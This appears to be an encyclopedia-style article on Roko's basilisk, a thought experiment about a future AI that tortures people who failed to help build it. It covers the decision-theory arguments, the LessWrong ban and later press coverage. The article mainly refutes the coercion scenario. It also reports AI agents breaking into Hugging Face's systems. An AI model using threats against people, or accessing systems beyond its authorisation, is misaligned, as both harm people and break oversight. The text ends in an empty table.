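# Roko's Basilisk and the Reputation of AI Risk Research Among Scientists

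## Roko's argument and why it was rejected

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence (AI) that punishes people who knew it might one day exist and did too little to help create it. A user named Roko posted it in July 2010 on the internet forum LessWrong, whose founder deleted the post and banned the subject. Websites, journalists and critics have retold the story since, often as evidence that people who worry about AI risk (here, the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction) belong to something like a cult. Whether that charge is fair depends partly on what Roko argued and on whether the people around him believed it, which most did not.

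Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded LessWrong the year before. It was a main meeting place of the rationalist community, a movement of bloggers and readers concerned with better reasoning and AI risk. Anyone who had earned a few points from other users' votes could post there. Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute (SIAI), a charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). SIAI wanted the first superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability, to be "Friendly", by which Yudkowsky meant that it would preserve human values. Roko was a prolific poster and an SIAI intern, according to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a volunteer-written site hostile to LessWrong. His argument combined two of Yudkowsky's ideas, both unfinished at the time.

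### The two ideas Roko combined

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was Yudkowsky's early answer to what goal a Friendly AI should have. Nobody can write down human values completely, so he proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, and then pursue that.

Timeless decision theory (TDT) concerns how an agent should choose when other agents can predict its choice. Philosophers call the puzzles behind it Newcomb-like problems, and the easiest to follow is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a paper on TDT's successor, gives a version with dollar payoffs. An agent and her perfect psychological twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If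 only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing.

Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among philosophers who work on such problems, an agent weighs only what her act will cause. Her act can't affect what her twin does in the other room, and defecting brings her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so she defects. The twin reasons identically, and they leave with $1,000 each. An agent who follows Yudkowsky's theory asks which conclusion her reasoning should reach, given that her twin is reasoning the same way. If she concludes that she should cooperate, both cooperate and she gets $1 million.

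An accurate prediction of an agent can play the same role as a copy of it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing in it if she expected the agent to take both. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because the contents can no longer change. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the prediction as depending on how the agent decides, so they calculate that taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. They do not claim that any signal travels back in time. On their account, the choice and the prediction match because both depend on how the agent decides, just as two working calculators show the same sum because they do the same arithmetic.

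TDT turns this into a rule that an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of every copy or accurate model of its reasoning. In 2010 the theory was still a sketch. Yudkowsky's paper on it was about 120 pages long, but he held back the formal algorithm because he wanted to add further steps.

### The argument

Roko was not the first to notice that such a theory might make threats possible. RationalWiki traces the phrase "acausal blackmail" to a March 2010 LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, based on Yudkowsky's account of TDT at an SIAI workshop. Acausal blackmail is a supposed threat between agents who cannot communicate, and it works only because one of them predicts what the other would do. On 23 July Roko applied the idea to people donating to reduce the risk of human extinction.

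In the argument, Alice is an agent who lives now, and Bob is an AI that will exist later. Each knows the other's source code, the full set of instructions that determines how an agent decides.

1. People will one day build Bob, a superintelligent AI that pursues humanity's CEV.
2. Bob will prefer to have existed sooner. Some 150,000 people die every day, and he could have saved many of them.
3. Alice can work out, before Bob exists, how he will treat people like her.
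4. If Alice foresees that Bob will punish her for holding back, she will give more to the cause.
5. Bob, who chooses by TDT, treats his own policy and Alice's forecast of it as a single decision. So he adopts the policy of punishing everyone who knew of the danger and gave less than they could, and he carries it out. If Alice has died in the meantime, he punishes a simulation of her.

In Roko's version, the people at risk were those who knew about threats to human survival and gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. People who had never heard of the problem were safe, because a threat cannot influence someone who does not know about it. Those who had thought about the threat itself were most at risk, because they came closest to having a mental model of Bob. Roko granted that this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".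 A mind that adds up everyone's welfare might accept the torture of a few people to save a great many.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI on CEV. In the comments he asked for CEV to be replaced by "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" (x-risk is short for existential risk). When another user objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob to SIAI's gates than to bring in money, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. Later reports that he was urging people to donate reverse his argument. He also offered donors who were already worried a way out, "the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which gave the post its title. It relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. A donor who bought a lottery ticket, firmly resolved to give away any winnings, would win in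 some branch and so would have kept her side of the bargain.

If Roko's argument were sound, explaining it to people would harm them. That would make it an information hazard, which is true or plausible information whose spread can cause harm. A standard example is instructions for making a dangerous weapon, whose victims are mostly people who never read them. A "basilisk" is an information hazard that harms the person who learns it. The word comes from the legendary serpent that killed with a glance, by way of David Langford's 1988 science fiction story "BLIT", in which certain images destroy the mind of anyone who sees them. A LessWrong user pointed out the resemblance in a comment on Roko's post, and another coined the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011.

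### The objections

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that an AI built on CEV would behave like Bob. He put the probability that a Friendly AI would torture people for failing to help create it at about zero, and said that if he expected a design to do this, he would build a different AI. Torture and blackmail violate ordinary human values, so an AI that used them would have failed at CEV's purpose. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because nobody in 2010 could derive what humanity's extrapolated wishes would contain, and Roko's worry was that they might be more ruthlessly utilitarian than CEV's designer hoped.

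The threat can also be made without CEV. In *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later forum post, a dissenting user replaces Roko's benevolent AI with any superintelligence that wants to maximise some quantity and can do so only if it exists. But if Bob may want anything, there are countless possible Bobs with rival demands. Some might punish Alice for obeying others, and she has no way to tell which to obey. The dissenter answers with a further speculation, that superintelligences able to threaten people across time could presumably also coordinate with one another across time.

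A plainer objection is that punishing Alice would achieve nothing. By the time Bob exists, she has already given or not given, so hurting her would use up resources without changing the past. An AI that follows causal decision theory, the standard theory, would therefore never do it. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the scheme, and it settles the matter for anyone who accepts that theory. But he developed TDT because he thought this style of reasoning loses money in cases such as Newcomb's problem, where people who follow it get only $1,000. Someone who takes one box there, although the contents are already fixed, cannot dismiss Bob merely because Alice's choice lies in his past. The argument could therefore trouble readers of LessWrong but almost no one else.

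Even an AI that follows TDT would do better to bluff, unless people could detect the bluff. Suppose that Bob gains 10 whenever an Alice pays and that punishing one costs him 1. He faces a hundred Alices, and thirty of them pay because they fear punishment. If he then punishes the other seventy, he ends with 230. If he punishes no one, he keeps the full 300. The thirty pay because they believe the threat, so Bob gains nothing by carrying it out. An Alice who could read his source code, however, would see through a bluff and keep her money.

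Real people do not have this knowledge, because nobody has the source code of a superintelligence that does not exist. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that no one on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even if they tried. The lack of knowledge removes Bob's motive to punish as well as Alice's fear. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction matches the choice because the predictor has an accurate model of the chooser. If Alice only imagines Bob, her picture of him will be the same whether or not the real Bob punishes, so he gains nothing by punishing. The twin dilemma also differs in that both parties want the connection between them, because it makes both richer, while Alice has good reason to avoid a connection with Bob.

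The dissenting post also replies that the argument is so short and general that a human and a superintelligence might each work through it and reach the same answer, and that this shared reasoning would be connection enough. But the case for ignoring threats is about as short, so both could also conclude that a threat would fail. The post gives no firm reason why they would conclude instead that it would work.

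Some of the premises concern the simulation. RationalWiki notes that the punishment frightens only a person who regards a simulated copy as herself, and that an AI reconstructing someone long dead would need data that no longer exists. This matters less for people who expect to be alive when superintelligence arrives.

### Why refusing removes the motive

People who accept theories like TDT give most weight to the objection that Alice can simply refuse. With the same figures as before, suppose also that paying costs Alice 10 and that she would lose 100 if punished. If Alice gives in to threats, Bob gains 10 by adopting the policy of punishing refusers, because she foresees it and pays, and he doesn't have to punish anyone. Without the policy he gains nothing, so he threatens her and she loses 10. If Alice never pays, whatever Bob would do, the policy brings him no money and he has to spend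 1 on punishing her, while without it he gets 0. He can read her source code, so he sees that a threat would leave him worse off. He therefore makes none, and she loses nothing.

The knowledge that made the blackmail possible thus also defeats it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the underlying step as choosing a policy, a complete plan that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe, instead of choosing each act when the time comes. The idea is part of updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Soares and Fallenstein add that even a causal decision theorist would choose an agent that refuses blackmail if he were deciding in advance what kind of agent to send into such a case.

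Yudkowsky and Soares worked through a harder version, in which the threat has already arrived. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim, unless the victim pays $1,000 within a day. The blackmailer cannot stop the program once it is running, and she starts it and sends a blackmail letter only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A causal decision theorist who receives the letter pays, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer predicts this and sends the letter. An agent who follows the newer theory would refuse to pay even after receiving the letter. The blackmailer usually predicts this too, so such an agent rarely receives one.

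Many people find that last step perverse. In a 2018 commentary, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wrote that it rests on Yudkowsky and Soares judging the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how well agents with that pattern fare. On the causal view, which judges each act by its effects from that moment on, the woman with the letter should pay and regret that she was the sort of person to receive it. The dispute makes little practical difference to the basilisk, because on the causal view Bob never punishes anybody, and on the rival view Alice refuses and he has no reason to threaten her.

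### What nobody has proved

In his angry reply to Roko, Yudkowsky said it was obvious that agents should make mutually beneficial bargains across time and ignore blackmail, but conceded that a formal proof would have to wait for a better version of TDT. No one has since given a general proof that TDT or its successors resist blackmail, or shown that they give in to it.

One difficulty is that if the blackmailer sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer, refusing carries an expected loss. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a refuser facing an error rate of 0.09% loses $900 on average, which is still better than paying $1,000. The two policies break even at 0.1%, and above that rate the victim should pay under their theory. (They print 0.011% as a rate at which she should pay, apparently a slip for 0.11%.) With the figures used for Alice, the break-even point is 10%, but it falls as the threatened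 punishment grows. With a punishment of 1,000,000 instead of 100, it would be 0.001%. Roko's AI threatened something close to hell, and against a threat of that size, the calculation favors refusing only if mistakes are extremely rare. In practice, Alice is protected because a real Bob would need to know a great deal about her, and she about him, before either had any reason to act.

The blackmailer in the 2017 paper also acts only when she expects payment. Bob might instead commit to punishing everyone who refuses, whatever the consequences. The table pairs each kind of Bob with each kind of Alice.

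| | Bob threatens only those who would pay | Bob punishes every refuser regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives in | Alice −10, Bob +10 | Alice −10, Bob +10 |
| Alice never pays | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Alice −100, Bob −1 |

Alice does better to pay if Bob's stubbornness is already settled, because losing 10 is better than losing 100. Bob does better to leave her alone if her refusal is already settled, because 0 is better than −1. Each therefore wants the other to have to take their policy as given, and resolute refusal and resolute extortion are both attempts to achieve this. Living first does not help Alice, because she is responding to her forecast of Bob. However, in every row, stubbornness earns Bob no more than selective threats do, and in some it earns him less, so he has a reason to adopt it only if it changes what Alice does. This makes refusal seem the more natural resting point, but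 does not prove that it is.

Yudkowsky has since suggested a way for an agent to deal with opponents who commit first. Suppose that two players must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing, and that one demands $6 while the other considers $5 fair. The second player should accept with a probability slightly below five in six, so that the demand earns just under $5 on average and the first player gains nothing by making it. He described this as a guess at what the correct theory would recommend. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory does best only in "fair" problems, where outcomes depend on what an agent does and not on which theory she follows, and they acknowledge having no formal definition of fairness. No one has a general method for working out which of two agents' decisions depend on each other, and how strongly, when the agents are not exact copies.

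Refusing may also fail to protect a person if Bob cannot tell people apart and has to threaten everyone or no one. If he gains 10 from each person who gives in and loses 1 for each who refuses, he comes out ahead when more than one person in eleven gives in. The dissenting post relies largely on this kind of calculation, arguing that because many people find the basilisk deeply disturbing and some seem likely to act on it, an AI might find the threat worthwhile. Its author acknowledges that the consensus on LessWrong is against this view. Being disturbed is also very different from giving in, and the calculation counts only people who would give in because of what the real Bob does, which again raises the question of how any of them could know what he does.

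## The deletion and the ban, 2010 to 2015

LessWrong readers were already raising objections in the comments when Yudkowsky publicly rebuked Roko. He deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject from the site for most of the next five years. Outsiders inferred that he and his readers had believed the argument.

### The reply and the deletion

Roko had written that an unnamed person at SIAI was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky quoted this at the top of his reply. He then called Roko an idiot, put whole sentences in capitals, and said he was banning the post because it would give people horrible nightmares and give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail against anyone foolish enough to think about them in sufficient detail. An account on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, reproduces most of what he wrote after the quotation.

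Bob, the AI, has no motive to punish Alice if she merely imagines him, but Yudkowsky held that such an AI could gain a motive only if someone thought about it in enough detail. On this view, a person who studies the scenario closely helps create the threat, even if she just wants to refute it.

Yudkowsky played the danger down almost at once, writing that he doubted anyone foolish enough to try knew the necessary detail, and that he was not sure he knew it himself. But he also told Roko that coming up with "a genuinely dangerous thought" takes real cleverness, and that he was disheartened that people could be clever enough to do that but not clever enough to keep quiet. He explained to readers puzzled by his capital letters that Roko had just done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things".

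Yudkowsky then deleted the post and its comments and left a second notice. The first reason he gave was that the original version had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He said this was enough to justify shutting the discussion down even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". He told members to stop discussing the topic and said he would ban any comment on it.

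*Roko's basilisk*, the RationalWiki article, puts the deletion "within four hours" but doesn't make clear whether that means four hours after the post or after Yudkowsky's reply. A comment in which Roko asks for a public promise that CEV will not use "negative incentives" is timestamped 1:37 pm on 24 July, the day after the post. If the comment came from the deleted thread, the post was up for at least half a day, and the four hours probably run from the reply. Roko left LessWrong soon afterwards and deleted everything else he had written there, which explains some of the gaps in the record.

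### The arguments of December 2010

By the autumn the ban had committed opponents. In September a user called waitingforgodel wrote that he had once found the people at SIAI nerdy but fun, but now found them frightening and cult-like and was no longer sure he wanted to help them. He blamed the change on Yudkowsky's reaction and Roko's removal. In October he announced that each time LessWrong censored a post or comment, he would raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001%. According to *Roko's basilisk*, he meant to do this by emailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of causing harmful regulation. Taken literally, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction meant nearly 7,000 deaths on average at the world population of the time.

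He opened *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, a post of 10 December, by asking whether a $100 fine for driving without a seat belt counts as blackmail. Later in the post he reported that Yudkowsky had censored something earlier that day and that he himself had carried out his threat twenty minutes later. Yudkowsky had told Roko that the right response to blackmail was to ignore it, and he now followed his own advice against a real opponent who was stubborn enough to carry out the punishment anyway.

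Roko had come back to the site that week under a new name. On 9 December he wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of the ideas that led him to the basilisk, or even clicked on the link that first brought him to them. He put the chance of harm at about 1 in 500. He remarked that a senior member of SIAI had once criticised him for not being prepared, at least in theory, to be tortured for the cause. He deleted this remark after another member's message led him to think he should not have posted it. Another user reposted it. Roko said that he had removed it of his own accord, but after the July deletion the removal could look like censorship, and members argued over whether SIAI had something to hide.

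The person Roko had in mind then replied at length. This person was close to SIAI and had shared rooms with Roko in Oxford while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute, a university research centre. By the roommate's account, they had been using philosophical thought experiments to find out how much each would really sacrifice for strangers, and the roommate had teased Roko for claiming more altruism than he felt. The roommate reported never having heard anyone at SIAI make oaths or promises of severe sacrifice.

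A sceptical member asked about the deleted post. The roommate answered that it rested on garbled versions of work the roommate had been doing in Oxford and discussed with Roko. The roommate said that Yudkowsky had meant well and had knowingly accepted damage to SIAI's public image to protect readers and others from harm. The roommate added that there were fairly good reasons to think the information would do most readers more harm than good, because it carried a small probability of a very large harm, but that new information could easily change that estimate.

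Still, the roommate said the deletion was clearly a mistake, because it had caused more alarm and uncertainty than Yudkowsky expected and led more people to read and think about the post than if he had left it alone. This is the Streisand effect, in which a visible attempt to suppress information spreads it. The roommate gave no readership figures, so the claim is a judgement. But the roommate sympathised with Yudkowsky's motives, shared some of his worry, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure.

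According to the roommate, Yudkowsky also recognised that he had made a mistake. Another participant doubted this, judging from Yudkowsky's comments that he would have preferred to remove the post quietly but still thought removing it loudly was better than leaving it up. Yudkowsky's conduct fits this second reading better, because he was still deleting comments that revived the subject. The roommate thought these further deletions were fairly but not entirely futile, and expected the ban to remain a single exception. The roommate offered to bet $500 against $50 that LessWrong would not ban another topic in the next 20 months, excluding cases such as spam, threats and stalking. Someone offering those odds would need to be about 91% sure of winning to expect to break even.

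Members also argued about the principle of the ban. One defender thought it was justified whether Roko was right or wrong, because a false post did not deserve protection and no informed person should want to see a true one. A critic replied that the ban also covered true statements about why the post was false, and that people learn something by working out why a false claim seemed plausible. The defender's argument does not address this objection, because it covers only the removal of the post itself.

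Others said that Yudkowsky had earned enough credibility on other subjects for members to trust him on this one. Their opponents answered that experts are often overconfident just outside their field, and that the decision depended largely on how people would react to censorship, which he had no special skill in judging. One of them also warned that the censorship would discourage scholars from studying Friendly AI.

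### Keeping the subject off the site

The ban became part of LessWrong's written moderation policy, under the label "toxic mindwaste". Moderators occasionally went through old threads and left pages full of "comment deleted" marks. Members who wanted to discuss the subject wrote posts so cryptic that few newcomers could have followed them.

*Roko's basilisk* maintains that the deleted discussions consisted mostly of counterarguments, so the most frightened readers lost access to what might have calmed them. Some of them wrote to RationalWiki's editors for help, which the editors give as their reason for writing the article. The editors were hostile to LessWrong and had a motive to tell the story this way, but Yudkowsky's own account of his method supports them on the main point. In 2014 he wrote that people with expert knowledge of an information hazard should never discuss it, not even to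 explain why a particular version fails, in case someone finds a way to repair it. Enforcing this rule requires removing refutations too.

Yudkowsky's two reasons for the ban therefore called for different policies. Readers who had nightmares about the threat needed to see the refutations, several of which were in the thread he had deleted. But on his theory, hiding the discussion protected anyone who might work out the threat's missing details. He chose the ban to protect such a person, although he doubted that one existed and Roko had already reported someone with nightmares.

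The ban also kept members from correcting outsiders. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor claimed that members believed merely knowing about a certain idea made it more likely to come true, and wrote, "Yes they really do believe that." According to the Alignment Forum account, the editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. Those comments were the easiest for an outsider to find because Yudkowsky had deleted the replies in which members rejected Roko's reasoning.

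The paragraph grew into a separate article, whose editors at first thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's programme when he was attacking it. LessWrong members who remembered the post could see the error and were free to correct it on other websites. On LessWrong, however, they could not explain what Roko had argued or report how many of them accepted it, so they had no page of their own to show a curious reader or a journalist. For several years RationalWiki was the main source on the episode.

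About two and a half years after the post, Yudkowsky opened a Reddit thread where LessWrong's members could talk without censorship. He joined the argument about the basilisk there, but *Roko's basilisk* criticizes him for mostly asserting that his opponents were wrong without showing why. He said an explanation might be dangerous, so his own rule prevented him from giving one.

### Yudkowsky's explanation on Reddit

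Yudkowsky explained himself more fully in another Reddit discussion in 2014. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a scholarly article that treats the thought experiment as a form of implicit religion, dates his comment to 4 August, about two and a half weeks after the magazine Slate brought the story to a wide audience. He said that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko and deleted the post. He had been shocked that someone could believe he had found an idea that would cause future AIs to torture people for thinking of it, and then promptly put it on the public internet. He compared this to the villains of the story "BLIT", who spray a deadly image on walls where strangers will see it.

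Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about CEV. He had dismissed that part without noticing and had thought instead about similar scenarios in general, some unknown one of which might survive the obvious objections. Their plausibility did not matter to him because he saw no benefit to anyone in learning about them. He said his mistakes were yelling and failing to make clear that he did not believe Roko's version.

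Yudkowsky wrote this four years after the event and had a reputation to defend, but the record from 2010 supports much of it. In his original reply he wrote of "distant superintelligences" in general and never suggested that an AI built on CEV would punish anyone. In December 2010 the roommate said that Yudkowsky's concern was more general than Friendly AI projects gone wrong, and that he had held it before Roko posted. This is the best evidence for Yudkowsky's later account, because it predates the magazine articles that gave him a reason to revise his story. In a LessWrong argument, a commenter also stated flatly that Roko's post was wrong, because a correctly programmed Friendly AI should not be a threat. The commenter was almost certainly Yudkowsky, since the person replying quoted Yudkowsky's published views as the commenter's own.

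Readers in July 2010 could not have known any of this. They would have found no statement in the reply or the notice that Roko was wrong about CEV. The site's founder wrote about a genuinely dangerous thought and an increased motive for extreme evil, then expressed a hope that the contents of the post were false. "Hopefully" conveys much less certainty than he described in 2014, although he may have been referring to the whole class of scenarios. Readers could reasonably conclude that he took the argument seriously. In a sense he did, because he feared something close to it, and in 2010 he attributed the danger more to what Roko had just done than to a variant that nobody had yet thought of.

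Yudkowsky's claim that exposure had no benefit partly fits his first reply, where he wrote that any worthwhile bargain with distant agents was a job for a Friendly AI, so people had nothing to gain from attempting one themselves. However, Roko had offered the argument as an objection to CEV, and finding a fault in such a design before anyone builds it would be a large benefit by SIAI's own standards. Yudkowsky could ignore that possibility only because he was sure the objection failed, and he had not told his readers so. His later explanation barely mentions the nightmares, which he had listed first in July 2010.

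### The end of the ban

By late 2014 the ban was weakening. In November the web comic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and members discussed it openly in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong thread with 234 comments. Several complained that a web search for the subject led to RationalWiki. One found nothing by Yudkowsky or from LessWrong on the first page of results. This member wanted an official page but had not written one, fearing that members would fight over it and delete each other's work. Another said that Yudkowsky could hardly object to people learning about the basilisk from RationalWiki after censoring it on LessWrong for years.

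Yudkowsky had not entirely stopped removing people. A former member of a LessWrong group on Facebook said in the thread that he and several others had lost access without warning a few months earlier, and that they had all discussed the Slate article. Yudkowsky replied that he had banned everyone he saw making stupid comments, and that people mocking the basilisk were only part of a general sweep. Another member pointed out that the timing looked awkward.

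On 5 October 2015 a member announced a new page on LessWrong's wiki that set out Roko's argument and the events that followed. The member also wrote that the ban was no longer in effect. RationalWiki's editors date the end of the ban to this announcement, though the xkcd thread shows that members had been discussing the argument fairly freely for almost a year. Moderators kept the right to delete especially low-quality discussions.

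The same member criticised Yudkowsky's handling of the affair, whether or not the argument was dangerous. If someone might have repaired Roko's argument, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by shouting at Roko on a public thread. If nobody could, the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with information that really is dangerous. A confused reader asked below the announcement whether there was anything to worry about, and the member who had written the announcement answered "No".

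## How the story has been told in the press

Because of the ban, journalists had little to work from besides RationalWiki's account. Some writers presented the story as a curiosity, and in 2018 several told it to explain how Elon Musk met the singer Grimes. By 2025 and 2026, critics were using it against people who warn of human extinction. Later writers repeated several mistakes from the early years.

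### RationalWiki, Slate and xkcd

RationalWiki's editors wrote *Roko's basilisk* for two audiences. For outsiders, they tell a comic story about clever people, advise replacing "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer", and describe the deletion as a "spectacular failure at community management". They also include a long section to reassure frightened readers. In it they list a dozen conditions that the threat depends on and point out that each added condition makes the story less probable, even though the extra detail makes it more gripping. They recommend seeing a therapist and talking to sensible people about something else.

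In July 2012 Nitasha Tiku profiled New York's futurists for BetaBeat, in an article that also made the cover of the New York Observer. She mentioned the deleted thread and repeated a rumour that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown. In February 2013 the science fiction writer Charles Stross raised an objection to the idea. If a superintelligence arises from a simpler AI that keeps improving itself, people alive today would have played only a remote part in its existence. Punishing them, he wrote, would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee her descendant. In June 2014 a member of the discussion site MetaFilter introduced the subject in *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, using text from RationalWiki and joking that readers might now face eternal torture.

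The story was a curiosity among people who spent a lot of time online until 17 July 2014, when the magazine Slate published David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" and it reached a much wider public. The article was mainly about the people involved. Auerbach described LessWrong users as "freaked out" and suggested that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". He worried less about the basilisk than about "people who believe themselves to have transcended conventional morality", and he expected no good to come of combining messianic ambitions, a lot of cash and a conviction of one's own infallibility.

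Auerbach therefore used the story as evidence about the character of people who worry about AI risk, and he barely addressed how many of them accepted Roko's argument. His remark about autism makes sense only if a fair number did, but his worry about morality doesn't depend on that, since a person can hold alarming views about sacrificing the few for the many and still think the basilisk is nonsense.

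Yudkowsky answered three days later in a comment on Marginal Revolution, an economics blog. He compared the basilisk to the Necronomicon, the cursed book in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, because the monster would be interested in eating a person's soul only if that person knew about it in detail. The point was sound, but the comparison might not have reassured someone who had just read the Slate article.

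In November the web comic xkcd published a strip about the AI-box experiment, a game in which one player acts as an imprisoned AI and tries to talk the other into letting it out. In the text that appears when a reader's cursor rests on the drawing, the cartoonist joked about building an AI to torment everyone who failed to make fun of "the Roko's Basilisk people". He made no argument about AI risk, though he took it for granted that such people exist. Yudkowsky responded with twelve paragraphs about RationalWiki. A participant in the LessWrong thread pointed out that nobody had brought up RationalWiki and said the response was a poor way to limit the damage. Yudkowsky also joked that future superintelligences would condemn people who talk about the basilisk to an eternity of forum posts about it.

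### Musk and Grimes

Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in the video for her 2015 song "Flesh Without Blood". The name combines Roko with rococo, the ornate style of eighteenth-century France. She explained that an AI would torture the character forever, but that she was also "kind of like Marie Antoinette". According to Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk*, Musk made the same pun in 2018 and contacted Grimes, who later said that he was the first person in three years to understand the joke. They became a couple.

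Vice and Live Science published explanations of the basilisk on 8 and 9 May 2018, treating it mainly as trivia about a famous couple. The Live Science headline was "This Horrifying AI Thought Experiment Got Elon Musk a Date". The basilisk had appeared on television a few weeks earlier, when a programmer in the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* cited it as his reason for agreeing to work on an AI.

Some of the coverage tried to explain the philosophy. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, published on 17 May, linked the basilisk to Newcomb's problem, which is more than most accounts attempt. But it described the predictor as someone who knows the future, perhaps through a time machine, and presented the paradox as depending on whether the player believes the predictor is infallible. The puzzle requires only a very reliable predictor.

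In November 2018 Grimes released "We Appreciate Power". Her press release promised that future AI overlords would see that listeners had supported their message and "be less likely to delete your offspring". The joke used the basilisk to recruit supporters for AI, which is the reverse of what Roko had wanted.

### The reviews of Yudkowsky's book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on decision theory, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a popular book arguing that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. Reviewers mentioned the basilisk when introducing Yudkowsky, although it was fifteen years old and had no role in the book's argument.

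The Las Vegas Review-Journal's review, *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, described LessWrong as "known for fomenting fringe concepts such as Roko's Basilisk". "Fomenting" implies that the forum was responsible for a post its founder deleted. A harsher review in the New Statesman (2025) mentioned that Musk and Grimes had bonded over a joke about a concept from Yudkowsky's forum. The reviewer placed this between early funding from the investor Peter Thiel and praise from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and concluded that the worst people in the world already admired Yudkowsky. The remark about Musk and Grimes is accurate, but it is very little evidence about whether Yudkowsky is right.

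In The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, the essayist was more candid about the story's influence on him. He wrote that however hard he tried while reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he could not forget that it came from "the same community of nerds that brought us Roko's Basilisk". He acknowledged that the story had lowered his expectations before he began. He also argued, without relying on the basilisk, that much of the book's case works only if AI systems become conscious, a question Yudkowsky and Soares treat as irrelevant.

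The basilisk now also appears regularly in neutral histories of the rationalist movement. A writer for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, called it a "notorious rationalist thought experiment" with a "convoluted logic" while explaining how rationalists came to fear that AI would manipulate people.

### Defector and The Contrarian, 2026

Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) shows how much of an argument a writer can now base on the story. Albert Burneko published it on 9 September, after two engineers from the AI company Anthropic had posted warnings on Twitter. One wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the other put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. One of the two, Jacob Coxon, had just quit.

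Burneko opens with the basilisk, which he calls popular among "the most exhausting humans who ever lived". He finds warnings about AI laughable when applied to present products, because "Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity". He offers little support for this because he thinks it is obvious. He says that, apart from Coxon, nearly everyone in the industry who predicts doom keeps working there. Burneko infers that they want the public to accept AI as inevitable, so that people stop asking whether to build it and ask only how. He suggests marketing and vanity as motives but grants that the engineers may be sincere. However, he says they do not believe in a future in which people decide together not to permit a technology that could kill them.

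Burneko describes the basilisk's "basic trick" as persuading people to treat an imagined future as fixed and to obey it in advance. He says this "makes the future into the past" and calls it fascist. His parallel with AI development is clever, because someone who fears a powerful AI and responds by helping to build one does resemble a person giving in to the basilisk.

But Roko wrote only about what might happen if people built such an AI, and Burneko leaves out Roko's conclusion that they should refuse to build it. Roko used the scenario to argue for the kind of choice that Burneko says it abolishes. The story also has no bearing on the engineers' estimates, because Burneko cites no sign that either of them believes in acausal blackmail or derived a figure from it. If the 10% is wrong, it is wrong for some other reason. Burneko's question about why the engineers stay in their jobs is fair,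 and the answer might show that they are hypocrites, but their forecasts could still be correct.

His comparison with autocorrect was also badly out of date by September. In July, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, published later that autumn, is as scornful of extinction talk as Defector is. Its writer nevertheless accepts the attack as "a strong demonstration of a dangerous technology", but objects to OpenAI presenting it as the discovery of a mysterious creature rather than as something the company had done.

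The Contrarian's writer argues that a future superintelligence makes an excellent "accountability sink", the author Dan Davies's term for anything that lets people pass responsibility along until nobody holds it. The more people discuss what a superintelligence might decide, the less they discuss what AI companies are deciding now. The basilisk is the extreme case, in which the future machine already controls the present. The writer also calls China "our geopolitical Roko's Basilisk", because politicians cite it as a reason why they cannot regulate AI. Like Burneko, the writer is attacking a sense of inevitability, and the basilisk works well enough as a metaphor for that. But the writer is wrong to call Yudkowsky "enormously influential in conjuring the specter of the Basilisk". He spent five years trying to stop people from mentioning it and has said that he never believed Roko's version.

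Other outlets still use the story in the old ways. 24sata's *Uznemirujući misaoni eksperiment oko AI-ja*, a Croatian tabloid feature circulating in 2026, tells readers that they have become targets by reading it. Head Topics' *Basilisco de Roku*, a Spanish-language article, presents the basilisk as a way to understand what AI executives believe, although it names no executive who believes in it.

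| Date | Outlet | Use of the story | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
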